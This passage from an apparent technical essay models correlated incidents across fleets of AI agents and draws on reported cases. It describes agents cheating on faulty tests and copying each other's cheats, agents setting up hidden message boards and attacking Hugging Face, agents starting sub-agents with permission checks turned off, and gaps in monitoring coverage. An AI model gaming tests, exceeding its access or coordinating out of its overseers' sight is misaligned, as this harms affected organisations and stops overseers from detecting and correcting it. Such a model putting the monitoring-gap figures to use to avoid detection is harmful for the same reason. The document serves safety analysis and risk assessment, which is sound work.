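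Partial pooling also handles contexts with no incidents. A regression with a fixed intercept for each context produces the same kind of infinite estimate as the two-stage beta fit, and software either fails or drops those contexts. The same happens when the groups are models. *Lumen-bench* had to exclude three models with no harmful outcomes from its regression, leaving 27. Excluding groups with no incidents is harmless for some comparisons within the remaining groups, but it biases an estimate of the mean rate upwards. A random-effects model can keep these groups because it gives them a low but nonzero rate.

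*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical models with resampling whole clusters. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times more stable than the resampling estimates as the amount of data changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* software fits hierarchical models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing framework.

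A few groups are not enough, however. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, ran five models five times each on 607 mathematics problems written to make AI fail. They fitted

xᵢₘ = γ₀ + γ₁Lᵢ + uₘ + vₘLᵢ + εᵢₘ

where xᵢₘ is the share of attempts that model m failed on problem i, Lᵢ is the logarithm of the problem's length in words (plus one), uₘ and vₘ are the model's own intercept and slope, and εᵢₘ is the remaining error. The estimated γ₁ was 0.118, so doubling a prompt's length went with a rise of about eight percentage points in the failure rate. The slopes varied little between models.

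Each intercept is the predicted failure rate for a problem with no words. The intercepts had a variance of 0.281, or a standard deviation of 53 percentage points, which Cabrera and colleagues read as evidence of large baseline differences. At about 90 words, the same estimates imply a standard deviation of roughly 16 points, close to the spread of the five models' average failure rates. Centring problem length at a typical value would have made the intercepts easier to interpret. The estimated correlation between intercepts and slopes is almost exactly −1, a common sign that the data contain too few groups to estimate both.

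Two other features of the regression would cause trouble with incident data. It is linear, so it can predict rates above 100% or, for rare incidents, below zero. Cabrera and colleagues mention the bounded outcome as one reason to treat the random slopes as descriptive. The regression also has no random effect for the problem, although all five AI models attempted the same problems. A problem that is unusually hard for its length raises all five failure rates, so treating them as independent probably makes the effect of length look more certain than it is. A logistic model with crossed random effects for problems and AI models would avoid both difficulties.

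### Large fleets with small rates

With very many copies and a very small rate, the number of copies hardly matters except through the expected count M = nμ. The binomial distribution within a context approaches a Poisson distribution, and the beta distribution of p approaches a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with no upper limit. The result is the gamma-Poisson model, also known as the negative binomial:

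P(K = k) = [Γ(k + α) / (k! Γ(α))] × [α/(α + M)]^α × [M/(α + M)]^k

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers, and α is the same shape parameter as in the beta distribution. The variance is M + M²/α, so a small α means strong clustering. Greenwood and Yule used this model for their factory accident data.

With α = 1 and M = 1, the gamma-Poisson probability of ten or more incidents is 1/2¹⁰, or 0.098%. The exact beta-binomial value for 100 copies is 0.081%. For 10,000 copies with a mean rate of 0.01%, the two models' values agree to within 1%. The gamma-Poisson model is convenient when the fleet size changes from hour to hour, because the analyst can make M proportional to the number of copies running in each window. The analyst needs only the incident count and the number of copies (or hours of use) for each window.

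The approximation requires p to be small even in bad contexts, not just on average. With the values fitted to the 50 contexts, α is about 0.05 and some contexts have high rates. For 100 copies, the gamma-Poisson model would predict more than 100 incidents in about 7 of every 100,000 windows.

### Matching the model to the situation

| Situation | Model to start with | Data it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
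| Known covariates, such as the prompt type or tool access | Logistic random-effects model, or beta-binomial regression if much variation remains | Covariates for every context, and their mix in deployment | Reading the intercept as the mean rate |
| Several levels of grouping | Nested or crossed random effects | Many groups at each level, with labels for every run | Leaving out a level, or estimating variances from a few groups |
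| A suspected trigger that the analyst cannot observe | Two-class finite mixture | At least three runs per context, and several contexts with the trigger | Assuming that no context is worse than the fitted dangerous class |
| Contexts where an incident is impossible | Zero-inflated model | Independent evidence of what prevents the incident | Treating a short clean record as proof of safety |
| A fault that could affect every copy | Common-shock model | Long records of simultaneous counts, including shocks without incidents | Setting the shock rate to zero because no shock has occurred yet |
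| One broad influence that varies smoothly | One-factor probit model | Repeated runs in many contexts | Confusing the latent correlation with ρ |
| A very large fleet with small rates everywhere | Gamma-Poisson model | Counts and fleet size for each window | Impossible counts when some contexts have high rates |
| Almost no incidents | Beta-binomial or hierarchical Bayesian model, under at least two priors | All contexts, including those without incidents | A result that depends mostly on the prior |

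## Telling a shared cause from influence between copies

All the models described so far, including those with common shocks, assume that copies act independently once the context is fixed. Contagion breaks this assumption because one copy's misbehaviour changes the probability that others in the same context misbehave. This can happen when copies read each other's messages, build on each other's code or find files that another copy left behind. An operator needs to distinguish contagion from a shared cause because separating the copies can stop contagion but doesn't remove a trigger they all share.

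### The same counts from two mechanisms

The Pólya urn, which Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya published in 1923, is the classic model of contagion. The urn starts with α red balls and β white ones. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each draw represents one copy, with red for an incident and white for good behaviour. Each incident therefore adds a red ball, which makes the next incident more likely.

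Suppose the urn starts with one red ball and 99 white ones. The chance that the first two copies misbehave and the third does not is 1/100 × 2/101 × 99/102. The chance that the first and third misbehave and the second does not is 1/100 × 99/101 × 2/102, which is the same. The order never matters, because it only rearranges the numbers on top. Any particular sequence with k incidents among n copies therefore has probability

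[α(α + 1)…(α + k − 1)] × [β(β + 1)…(β + n − k − 1)] / [(α + β)(α + β + 1)…(α + β + n − 1)]

This equals B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β). Multiplying by C(n, k), the number of such sequences, gives the beta-binomial formula.

One distribution thus fits two different situations. In the first, each context has its own p, drawn from Beta(1, 99), and copies do not influence one another. In the second, all contexts are identical and copies influence one another as in the urn. We cannot distinguish the two using counts from separate batches, however many batches there are. The order of incidents within a batch does not help either, because both situations give any particular order the same probability. The mathematician William Feller made this point in 1943, calling the second situation "true contagion" and the first "apparent contagion", and warned that a good fit is not evidence of either.

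In the urn, a copy that behaves well makes the next incident less likely, which exactly balances the effect of incidents and keeps the mean rate at 1%. Real influence may be one-sided. Suppose each incident adds one percentage point to every later copy's probability of an incident, and good behaviour has no effect. Each new copy then multiplies the expected value of "incidents so far plus one" by 1.01. The expected number of incidents among 100 copies is 1.01¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7, so the mean rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

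| Mechanism | Mean rate when copies interact | Chance of ten or more among 100 | The same chance if copies are isolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1% | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Shared cause, Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pólya urn | 1% | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| One-sided contagion | 1.7% | 8.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

One-sided contagion is also hard to recognise from counts. A beta-binomial with α = 1 and a mean of 1.7% gives the same 0.89% chance of ten or more incidents without any influence between copies.

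### Evidence that can separate them

The timing of incidents can help distinguish a shared cause from influence between copies. If a shared cause lasts for the whole window, the hundredth copy to act has the same average rate as the first. Under the one-sided contagion above, the rate climbs from 1% for the first copy to 2.7% for the hundredth. But a shared cause that begins partway through the window, such as a tool breaking at noon, also makes the rate rise.

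Records of communication are more informative because they can show whether a copy had seen another's misbehaviour before misbehaving itself. Such records are often missing. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning.

Similar behaviour is weak evidence that one copy imitated another, even when the copies were in contact. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents built on one model started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". Anthropic attributes such coincidences to the agents' shared model and similar contexts, whereas people who all chose that name would probably have talked to each other first.

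The best evidence comes from experiments. An evaluator can run two batches in each of many contexts, one with the copies isolated and one with them connected. Correlation within the isolated batches must come from a shared cause. If the connected batches have a higher mean rate or more clustering, the difference is due to interaction. Alternatively, the evaluator can plant an incident in a randomly chosen half of the batches and see whether more copies misbehave in those batches. In both designs, the evaluator should randomise whole batches, because copies within a batch affect one another. The sample size is then closer to the number of batches than to the number of copies.

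### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments of this kind, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited bypassing tests or writing code for particular test inputs. An agent could obey by submitting correct code that failed the faulty test or by reporting the fault. It cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

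Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 and 16, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, with each piece marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That comparison alone does not prove contagion, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. Vaid dealt with this by planting records, so that the experimenter decided what each agent saw. The results show that the strength of contagion depends heavily on the model. With one accepted cheat in the record, 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 44% when the record contained none. The corresponding rates were 86% and 9% for GPT-4.1, and 58% and 17% for GPT-5.6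 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 runs with an accepted cheat in view.

The experiments also found a shared cause. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty, so they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see the sentence. An analyst who had only the final counts from these teams could easily have attributed all the cheating to imitation.

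Agents sometimes copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Influence can therefore carry over from one time window to the next if copies keep their context, and clearing the context removes most of it.

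To study spread at a larger scale, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' latest code. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. No code was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

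The 44% and 2% are less clear-cut than the results from planted records, because only the first cheater was planted and the later ones arose within the network. Seeing honest teammates fail could also increase cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty. On a second problem, agents in the networks followed the rule in all 3,055 submissions, despite the planted cheater. The probability of passing on misbehaviour therefore varies with context, as p does.

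### When spread dies out

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to write prompts that would make an agent adopt a belief and pass it on, then put one such agent in a team of six working on a shared coding project. Harmful beliefs, such as the supremacy of AI over humans, generally spread less well than harmless ones, such as a love of whales. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 agents adopted AI supremacy, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agents did not. A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection, and the researchers call the risk "real but currently limited".

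Ideas also passed along chains of up to ten agents whose memory, apart from saved files, was wiped between meetings. Many ideas kept spreading but lost their original content. One about the rights of AI systems turned into a general promise to treat other minds as real. The number of agents passing on an idea can therefore stay high while the number behaving harmfully falls.

Whether an idea dies out depends on how many new adopters each adopter produces. If an agent meets c others and passes the idea to each with probability q, it produces R = cq new adopters on average. When R is below 1, each original case leads to R further cases, then R², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R) cases including the original. A rate of 1% among isolated agents thus becomes about 2% when R is 0.5 and 5% when R is 0.8, as long as only a small part of the fleet is affected. When R is above 1, one case can spread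 to much of the fleet. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the equivalent condition that spread tends to be exponential if agents meet more than 1/q others.

Warnings were less reliable in Vaid's experiments. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted. The two studies' results may differ because a cheat helps an agent finish its own task, while a belief about AI supremacy distracts from it. This gives an operator more reason to worry about shortcuts on assigned work spreading between agents than about strange ideologies doing so.

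### Larger groups can behave differently

A fitted beta-binomial does not carry over to deployments of other sizes if group size itself changes behaviour. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which random pairs of agents each chose one of two words and scored points if they matched. Each agent remembered its last five rounds. To simulate large groups, the researchers measured a model's probability of choosing each word given every possible memory, then ran the game using those probabilities.

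For one pair of words, GPT-4o agents had no initial preference, but their groups tended to agree on one particular word. The probability of agreeing on it was 60% with 3 agents, 72% with 10, 98% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. Interaction could also reverse a preference, as with Llama 3.1 agents that individually favoured one word of another pair but tended to settle on the other in groups of six or more.

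The game involves choosing words rather than misbehaving, and it rewards agreement directly, which most deployments do not. The study is still a strong reason not to extrapolate from ten interacting copies to a thousand. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, so analysts have no general correction to apply. For this reason, Flint and colleagues call for tests across a range of group sizes.

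### The message board in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of cybersecurity tasks, each in its own isolated environment. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

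Influence between agents clearly played a part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack. The share taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent shared a technical breakthrough. Agents also assigned work to one another and mentioned helping their peers in their reasoning. Sharing technical information is a form of contagion even if it doesn't change what other agents are willing to do, because it lets them do something they couldn't do before.

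But the agents' behavior also had a shared cause. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. Agents with impossible tasks searched for ways to cheat, and some found the board that way. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to take part.

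Training was another cause the agents shared. The research model behind most of the activity was trained while agents were already using improvised message boards, and OpenAI believes the training reinforced the habit. On July 6, two days before the main board appeared, OpenAI replaced the software repository, which erased an earlier board. Even without the old messages, agents in the new tests soon created another board, and about five hours later an agent unaware of it set up the one that most of them came to use.

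It is uncertain how much the messages added. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson separates spread between agents from spread through a shared environment, and notes that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 90% therefore describes a group that was in effect self-selected. METR's transcripts also cover only agents that used the board, so there is no comparison group of similar agents that never saw it. Dividing 700 by the tens of thousands of agents launched would give a participation rate of a few percent at most, but most of those agents never had the chance to join.

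In one small case, METR could use the records to distinguish copying from independent invention. An agent created a personal mailbox on the board, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, and its reasoning indicated that it had arrived at the idea independently, to deal with the large number of messages on the main page. The first clear case of copying came later, when an agent inspected an existing mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. A count of mailboxes alone would not show which were copied.

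### Accounts left for later runs

Copies can influence each other even if they never run at the same time. In the UK AISI's cybersecurity test, where 10 of 122 runs involved unsanctioned actions, one agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub. According to AISI, the messages offered to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them. Each run had its own virtual machine, but they all had internet access.

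This weakens any analysis that treats the ten affected runs as independent events. It does not establish that the messages caused the later misbehaviour, since a faulty prompt had also misled agents in some runs. An analyst with the full transcripts could check whether each agent's first unsanctioned action came before or after it read the messages. If the action came first, the messages may have changed what the agent did next but cannot explain why the agent started misbehaving.

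### What isolation changes

An operator who suspects contagion can isolate the copies by removing shared files, accounts and public pages as well as direct messages. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran, agents acting as competing sellers used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny after the researchers had removed every direct channel. If isolation is impractical, an operator can reduce the spread by clearing context between tasks, keeping rejected work out of shared records and posting warnings early. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

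None of these measures removes a shared trigger. A hundred isolated copies given the same impossible task or misleading instruction can still all misbehave on the same day. The operator has to change what they share, for example by correcting the task or the prompt. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure during these cybersecurity tasks and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

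Evaluators usually test copies in isolation, which can give a rate much too low for copies that will work together. Vaid's figures give a rough idea of the size of the error. Without the sentence about acceptance, about 6% of agents cheated when the record was empty and 81% cheated when they could see an accepted cheat. Suppose that a team starts with an empty record, its members act independently in the first round, and everyone reads the record before the second. The expected cheating rate in the second round is 22% for a team of 4, 52% for 16 and 81% for 100. The rate rises with team size because a larger team is more likely to include someone who cheated in the first round. This assumes that one cheat is as persuasive in a long record as in a short one, which may not be true.

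If the copies will interact in deployment, the analyst should therefore test them in whole groups, at or near the planned size, and record one incident count per group. This takes a lot of compute, since a group of 100 copies provides only one observation of K. Tests on isolated copies are still useful because they estimate how much of the clustering would remain if the operator cut every connection between copies.

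## Calculating the chance of a large simultaneous event

Even an evaluator who tests copies in whole groups will rarely see a large event. Under Beta(1, 99), ten or more of 100 copies misbehave together with probability 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, so an evaluator would have to test about 1,200 groups of 100, on average, to observe one such event. Analysts therefore have to calculate the tail probability from a fitted model. They choose the threshold k, group the copies by shared context, compute P(K ≥ k), and allow for uncertainty in the parameters.

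### From a harm threshold to a probability

The analyst should base the threshold, k, on the harm. It might be the number of copies that could swing a vote, or the number of incidents that staff can contain in a day. The analyst also has to decide whether k is a fixed number or a share of the fleet. Under Beta(1, 99), growing the fleet from 100 copies to 1,000 in one context raises the chance of at least ten incidents from 0.08% to 39%, because the average count is now ten. The chance that at least 10% of the fleet misbehaves falls from 0.08% to 0.005%. Clustering raises the chance of reaching a threshold only when the threshold is well above the average. For ten or more incidents among 1,000 copies, the independence model gives 54%, compared with 39% under clustering.

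To sort the copies into groups, the analyst lists what each one will share with others during the window, such as its prompt, tools, data sources and model version. If every copy will work in one context that an evaluator has already tested, the analyst uses the rate for that context. For example, Anthropic confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of the UK AISI's cybersecurity challenge. At that rate, 100 more copies on the same challenge would produce about 21 incidents, and ten or more would be almost certain. Even at 11%, the lower end of the 95% interval, the chance of ten or more would be roughly 70%. If nobody knows which context the copies will meet, the analyst needs the mixing distribution.

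For a single group, the beta-binomial formula or one of its alternatives gives P(K ≥ k) directly. For two independent groups, the analyst adds up every way of reaching the same total:

P(K₁ + K₂ = k) = Σⱼ P(K₁ = j) P(K₂ = k − j)

Repeating this adds further groups one at a time. Simulation is easier when groups overlap, as when copies with different prompts use the same tool. For each simulated window, the analyst draws the shared factors, then a value of p for each group, then a binomial count for each group. The share of windows with k or more incidents estimates the tail probability, P. For a standard error of about 10% of the estimate, the analyst needs roughly 100/P windows. If P is 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, that is about 120,000 windows.

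Parameter uncertainty can change the answer a great deal. The best fit to the 50 contexts gave a 3.2% chance of ten or more incidents among 100 copies. With ρ at the lower end of its 95% interval and the mean refitted, the chance is 0.8%. At the upper end, again with the mean refitted, it is 5.7%. For 50 or more incidents, the corresponding chances are about 2 in 100 million and 2.4%. To account for this uncertainty, a Bayesian analyst can draw a new pair of parameters from the posterior before each simulated window. Otherwise, the analyst can bootstrap whole contexts, refit the model each time and report the spread of results.

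### Why a larger fleet does not average the risk away

Within a context, the share of copies that misbehave, K/n, has mean p and standard deviation √[p(1 − p)/n]. As n grows, the standard deviation shrinks to zero and the share settles at p itself. The chance that at least a fraction x of a very large fleet misbehaves is therefore the chance that p is at least x. For Beta(1, 99), integrating the density from x to 1 gives

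P(p ≥ x) = (1 − x)⁹⁹

At x = 0.1 this is 0.9⁹⁹, or about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

| Copies in one context | Incidents needed for 10% | Independence model | Beta(1, 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 10 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 10⁻⁶⁴ | 4.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Limit | 10% of the fleet | 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The clustered probability falls at first because, with 100 copies, most counts of ten or more require both an unusually high p and some chance variation that raises the count. A larger fleet averages out the chance variation but not the variation in p. When clustering is strong, chance variation contributes little to begin with. The model fitted to the 50 contexts gives 3.2% with 100 copies and 3.0% in the limit, so making that fleet a thousand times larger would hardly lower the risk.

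### Dividing the fleet between contexts

Spreading copies across more contexts reduces the risk of a large simultaneous event if the contexts are independent. When a very large fleet is split equally among G such contexts, the share of copies that misbehave approaches the average of G separate values of p, which has variance Var(p)/G. The table covers 100 copies with p drawn from Beta(1, 99), so the expected count is one incident in every row.

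| Contexts × copies in each | Design effect | At least one incident | Ten or more incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 | 1.98 | 0.50 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 × 50 | 1.49 | 0.56 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 × 20 | 1.19 | 0.60 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 × 10 | 1.09 | 0.62 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 100 × 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

Dividing the fleet into ten groups of ten reduces the chance of a large event by a factor of about 900. That chance is still about 12 times what it would be under independence, even though a design effect of 1.09 looks close to independence. The divided fleet also has incidents on more days, which could make it look less safe.

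These gains depend on the groups having nothing important in common. Suppose that on one day in 100, something puts all ten groups in the same context, so that they share one value of p. The chance of ten or more incidents becomes 0.01 × 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.99 × 8.9 × 10⁻⁷, or about 9 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the chance for separate groups. The design effect rises only from 1.09 to 1.10, so ordinary variance estimates would almost certainly not reveal the connection between the groups.

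A model update links the copies because it can change all their weights on the same day. It may also make earlier test results out of date. Products with different names can also share weights. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. An operator who splits a fleet between them still runs every copy on the same weights. Broadwater mentions provider-side causes, such as temporary service faults and rate limiting, which could affect copies that have no prompt or tool in common.

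The four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems from one partner's faulty test environments show how hard such connections are to see in advance. Each case involved a different model, so an analyst who grouped runs by model would have put them in four separate contexts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats the cases as a supply-chain problem because they shared a partner. The outlet had reported in the summer that breaches at three laboratories involved one vendor, so a shared supplier can connect the fleets of competing companies.

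### From one day to a year

If each day brings a fresh context, the chance of at least one large event in D days is

1 − (1 − q)^D

where q is the chance on one day. With q = 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, this comes to about 26% over a year. The independence model's 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ gives about 3 × 10⁻⁵. An event that looks negligible on any one day under the clustered model is therefore a serious possibility for an operator who runs the fleet all year.

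If a context lasts the whole year, so that p is drawn only once from Beta(1, 99), and each copy still acts independently from day to day, the chance of at least one day with ten or more incidents falls to about 4%. The expected number of such days is 0.3 per year whether contexts last all year or change daily. However, a year with at least one such day has about seven on average when the context lasts all year, compared with 1.2 when contexts change daily.

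Persistence also changes what an operator should do after the first bad day. If exactly ten copies misbehaved today and the context will be the same tomorrow, the updated distribution of p is Beta(11, 189), and the chance of ten or more incidents tomorrow is 8.6%. With a fresh context, it would still be 0.08%. Pausing the fleet is therefore much more valuable if the context will persist. A prompt may stay in use for months, while a broken tool may be back in service within hours, so the simulation should redraw each shared factor about as often as it changes in practice.

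When q, the daily chance of a large event, is uncertain, the correct method is to calculate the yearly chance for each possible value of q and then average the results. This matters over long periods because an error in q is the same every day. Suppose q is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. The yearly chances are 3.6% and 97.4%, which average to 50.5%. Putting the average q, 0.505%, into the formula instead gives 84%, which is too high.

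### Fewer warnings and larger episodes

Clustering packs incidents into fewer days, so an operator gets fewer warnings. The table compares three models of 100 copies that share a fresh context each day. All three models have a mean rate of about 1%.

| | Independence model | Beta(1, 99) | Fit to the 50 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days without an incident | 37% | 50% | 85% |
| Average count on days with an incident | 1.6 | 2.0 | 6.8 |
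| Chance of a week without an incident | 0.09% | 0.8% | 33% |
| Average number of smaller incident days before the first with ten or more | 8 million | about 620 | 3.5 |

If incidents were independent, an operator could learn from a great many small incidents before a large one. In the model fitted to the 50 contexts, about 22% of days with any incident have ten or more, so the operator's first incident day could easily be a large one. Under this model, a third of all weeks are quiet, so a quiet week is weak evidence of safety. Small incidents are still informative, but the operator has less time to use the information.

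Near misses would help if they were more common than incidents. For example, an operator could record every time a copy tries a forbidden action and a permission check stops it. But the same trigger may cause both near misses and incidents, and then the near misses will occur in the same few windows as the incidents.

### Would repeated attempts be noticed?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) depends partly on warnings arriving in time. It assesses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation could use that access to cause catastrophic harm. It claims that such harm "is likely to be mitigated" when it is reversible and comes from Anthropic's internal use of its models, except when models quietly do slightly worse work across many tasks. The argument has four steps: a model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic monitors,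 at least one would be detected, and Anthropic would then respond.

If monitoring catches each attempt with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one of r attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^r, so detection is much more likely with several attempts than with one. Ai.rud.is describes automated monitors that cover 25% of potentially impactful tool calls in common coding setups, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. If the monitor recognises every harmful attempt in its sample, the chance of catching at least one of ten attempts is 94% at the 25% rate and 2% at the 0.2% rate. Even with 100 attempts, the chance at the lower rate is only 18%. According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led to Anthropic's latest change of risk rating occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

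Detection can also cluster. Whether anyone monitors an attempt depends on two parts of the context, the software and the account, which many copies may share. If s varies between contexts, a series of attempts is more likely to escape notice entirely than the average s suggests. Suppose Anthropic monitored a quarter of contexts completely and the rest not at all. Ten attempts in ten independent contexts would have a 94% chance of producing at least one detection, but ten attempts in one context would have a 25% chance.

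Ai.rud.is recounts a case from the report in which one setup weakened several protections at once. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with permission checks turned off, and these were not monitored either. One of them deleted many jobs, probably by mistake, which revealed the problem. Running more agents in that setup would not have given the monitors more chances to detect it.

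The monitors may also share weaknesses with the models they watch, since both are versions of Claude. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue that adding layers of protection helps only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful attempts, together they miss 1% when their failures are independent, but 10% when they fail on the same attempts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises a similar concern about a second-stage filter that reduces false alarms about 185-fold but, in two cases, discards most of the true alarms. Random losses would matter less, because other attempts would still reach a human reviewer, whereas a filter that always discards the same kind of attempt could hide a whole series.

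The faulty test environments give mixed evidence on whether Anthropic would notice repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company's website in four runs, yet Anthropic found this only when it searched about 141,000 old transcripts. Thezvi cites the delay as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice. The first search also missed some transcripts with internet access, and an incident from January came to light only in August. Anthropic then ran a wider search, in which Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first stage, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The repeated attempts left evidence that a thorough search could find, but Anthropic searched months after some of them.

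The four steps also don't account for the time between attempts. If a hundred attempts are spread over a year, Anthropic has time to respond after the first detection, but a hundred in one hour may all be over before anyone reads the alert. Anthropic's main monitoring runs after the fact, and its researchers manually review about 50 cases a week. Late detection can still be enough for the claim as written, because the claim covers only reversible harm and the report treats irreversible harm separately. But harm from a larger event may be harder to reverse.

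### Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment

The report distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which affects a broad range of inputs and should appear in training or testing, from context-dependent misalignment, which occurs under conditions so narrow that tests may miss it. Anthropic considers unknown, severe pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". It makes a weaker claim about context-dependent misalignment, that the expected harm is low, and lists as a limitation that some forms may be "harder to find and more harmful than we expect".

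Two models that each misbehave in 0.01% of runs can have different mixing distributions. One might misbehave at the same rate in every context, while the other always misbehaves in one context out of 10,000 and never in the rest. A test with one run in each of 1,000 randomly chosen contexts has about a 10% chance of finding an incident, whichever model it is run on.

Suppose 100 copies of each model share a fresh context every day. The first model produces three or four incidents a year, almost always one at a time. If monitoring catches 25% of them, Anthropic has a 60% chance of noticing the problem within the year, probably before two copies have misbehaved on the same day. The second model produces no incidents in 96% of years. When its dangerous context arrives, all 100 copies misbehave, and the monitors almost certainly catch some of them, but there were no earlier attempts they could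 have caught. The expected number of attempts is the same for both models. The argument from repeated attempts is therefore much weaker for the second kind of misalignment, which tests are also more likely to miss.

Thezvi doubts that the distinction is reassuring, and points out that the dangerous context could be one in which the model is confident that nobody is testing it. More tests would not help then, because none would include that context. The calculation for 1,000 contexts would also not hold, because it assumes that the evaluator draws them from real use.

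Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers the report thoughtful and its assessment of present risk broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates "very widespread correlated failures" in the places where they would do the most harm. For example, many agents inside an AI company work from the same code repository, and something in it could make them all misbehave at once. No agent would need a lasting goal or a plan to wait for the right moment, so evidence that current models lack such goals does not rule this out. Anderson regards such failures as less dangerous than deliberate coordination, but expects many of the report's arguments to weaken as models become more capable and companies train more of them to work together.

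The calculations in this section support Anderson's concern about correlation, though neither Anderson's essay nor the four incidents show how likely a widespread failure is. According to Anthropic, each incident involved a single copy of Claude with no attempt to coordinate. The incidents are evidence that a shared fault can affect several models, but not that it will affect hundreds of copies on the same day. Anthropic has considered the spread of misbehaviour before, in a section of its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview about what limits the propagation of context-dependent misalignment.

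An outside check would need data on timing and monitoring coverage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. With access to the logs, reviewers could list every known harmful attempt with its time, its context and whether a monitor flagged it. They could then calculate how often several attempts came before the first response and check whether the missed attempts came from the same few contexts.

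## How far the answer depends on the assumed spread of probabilities

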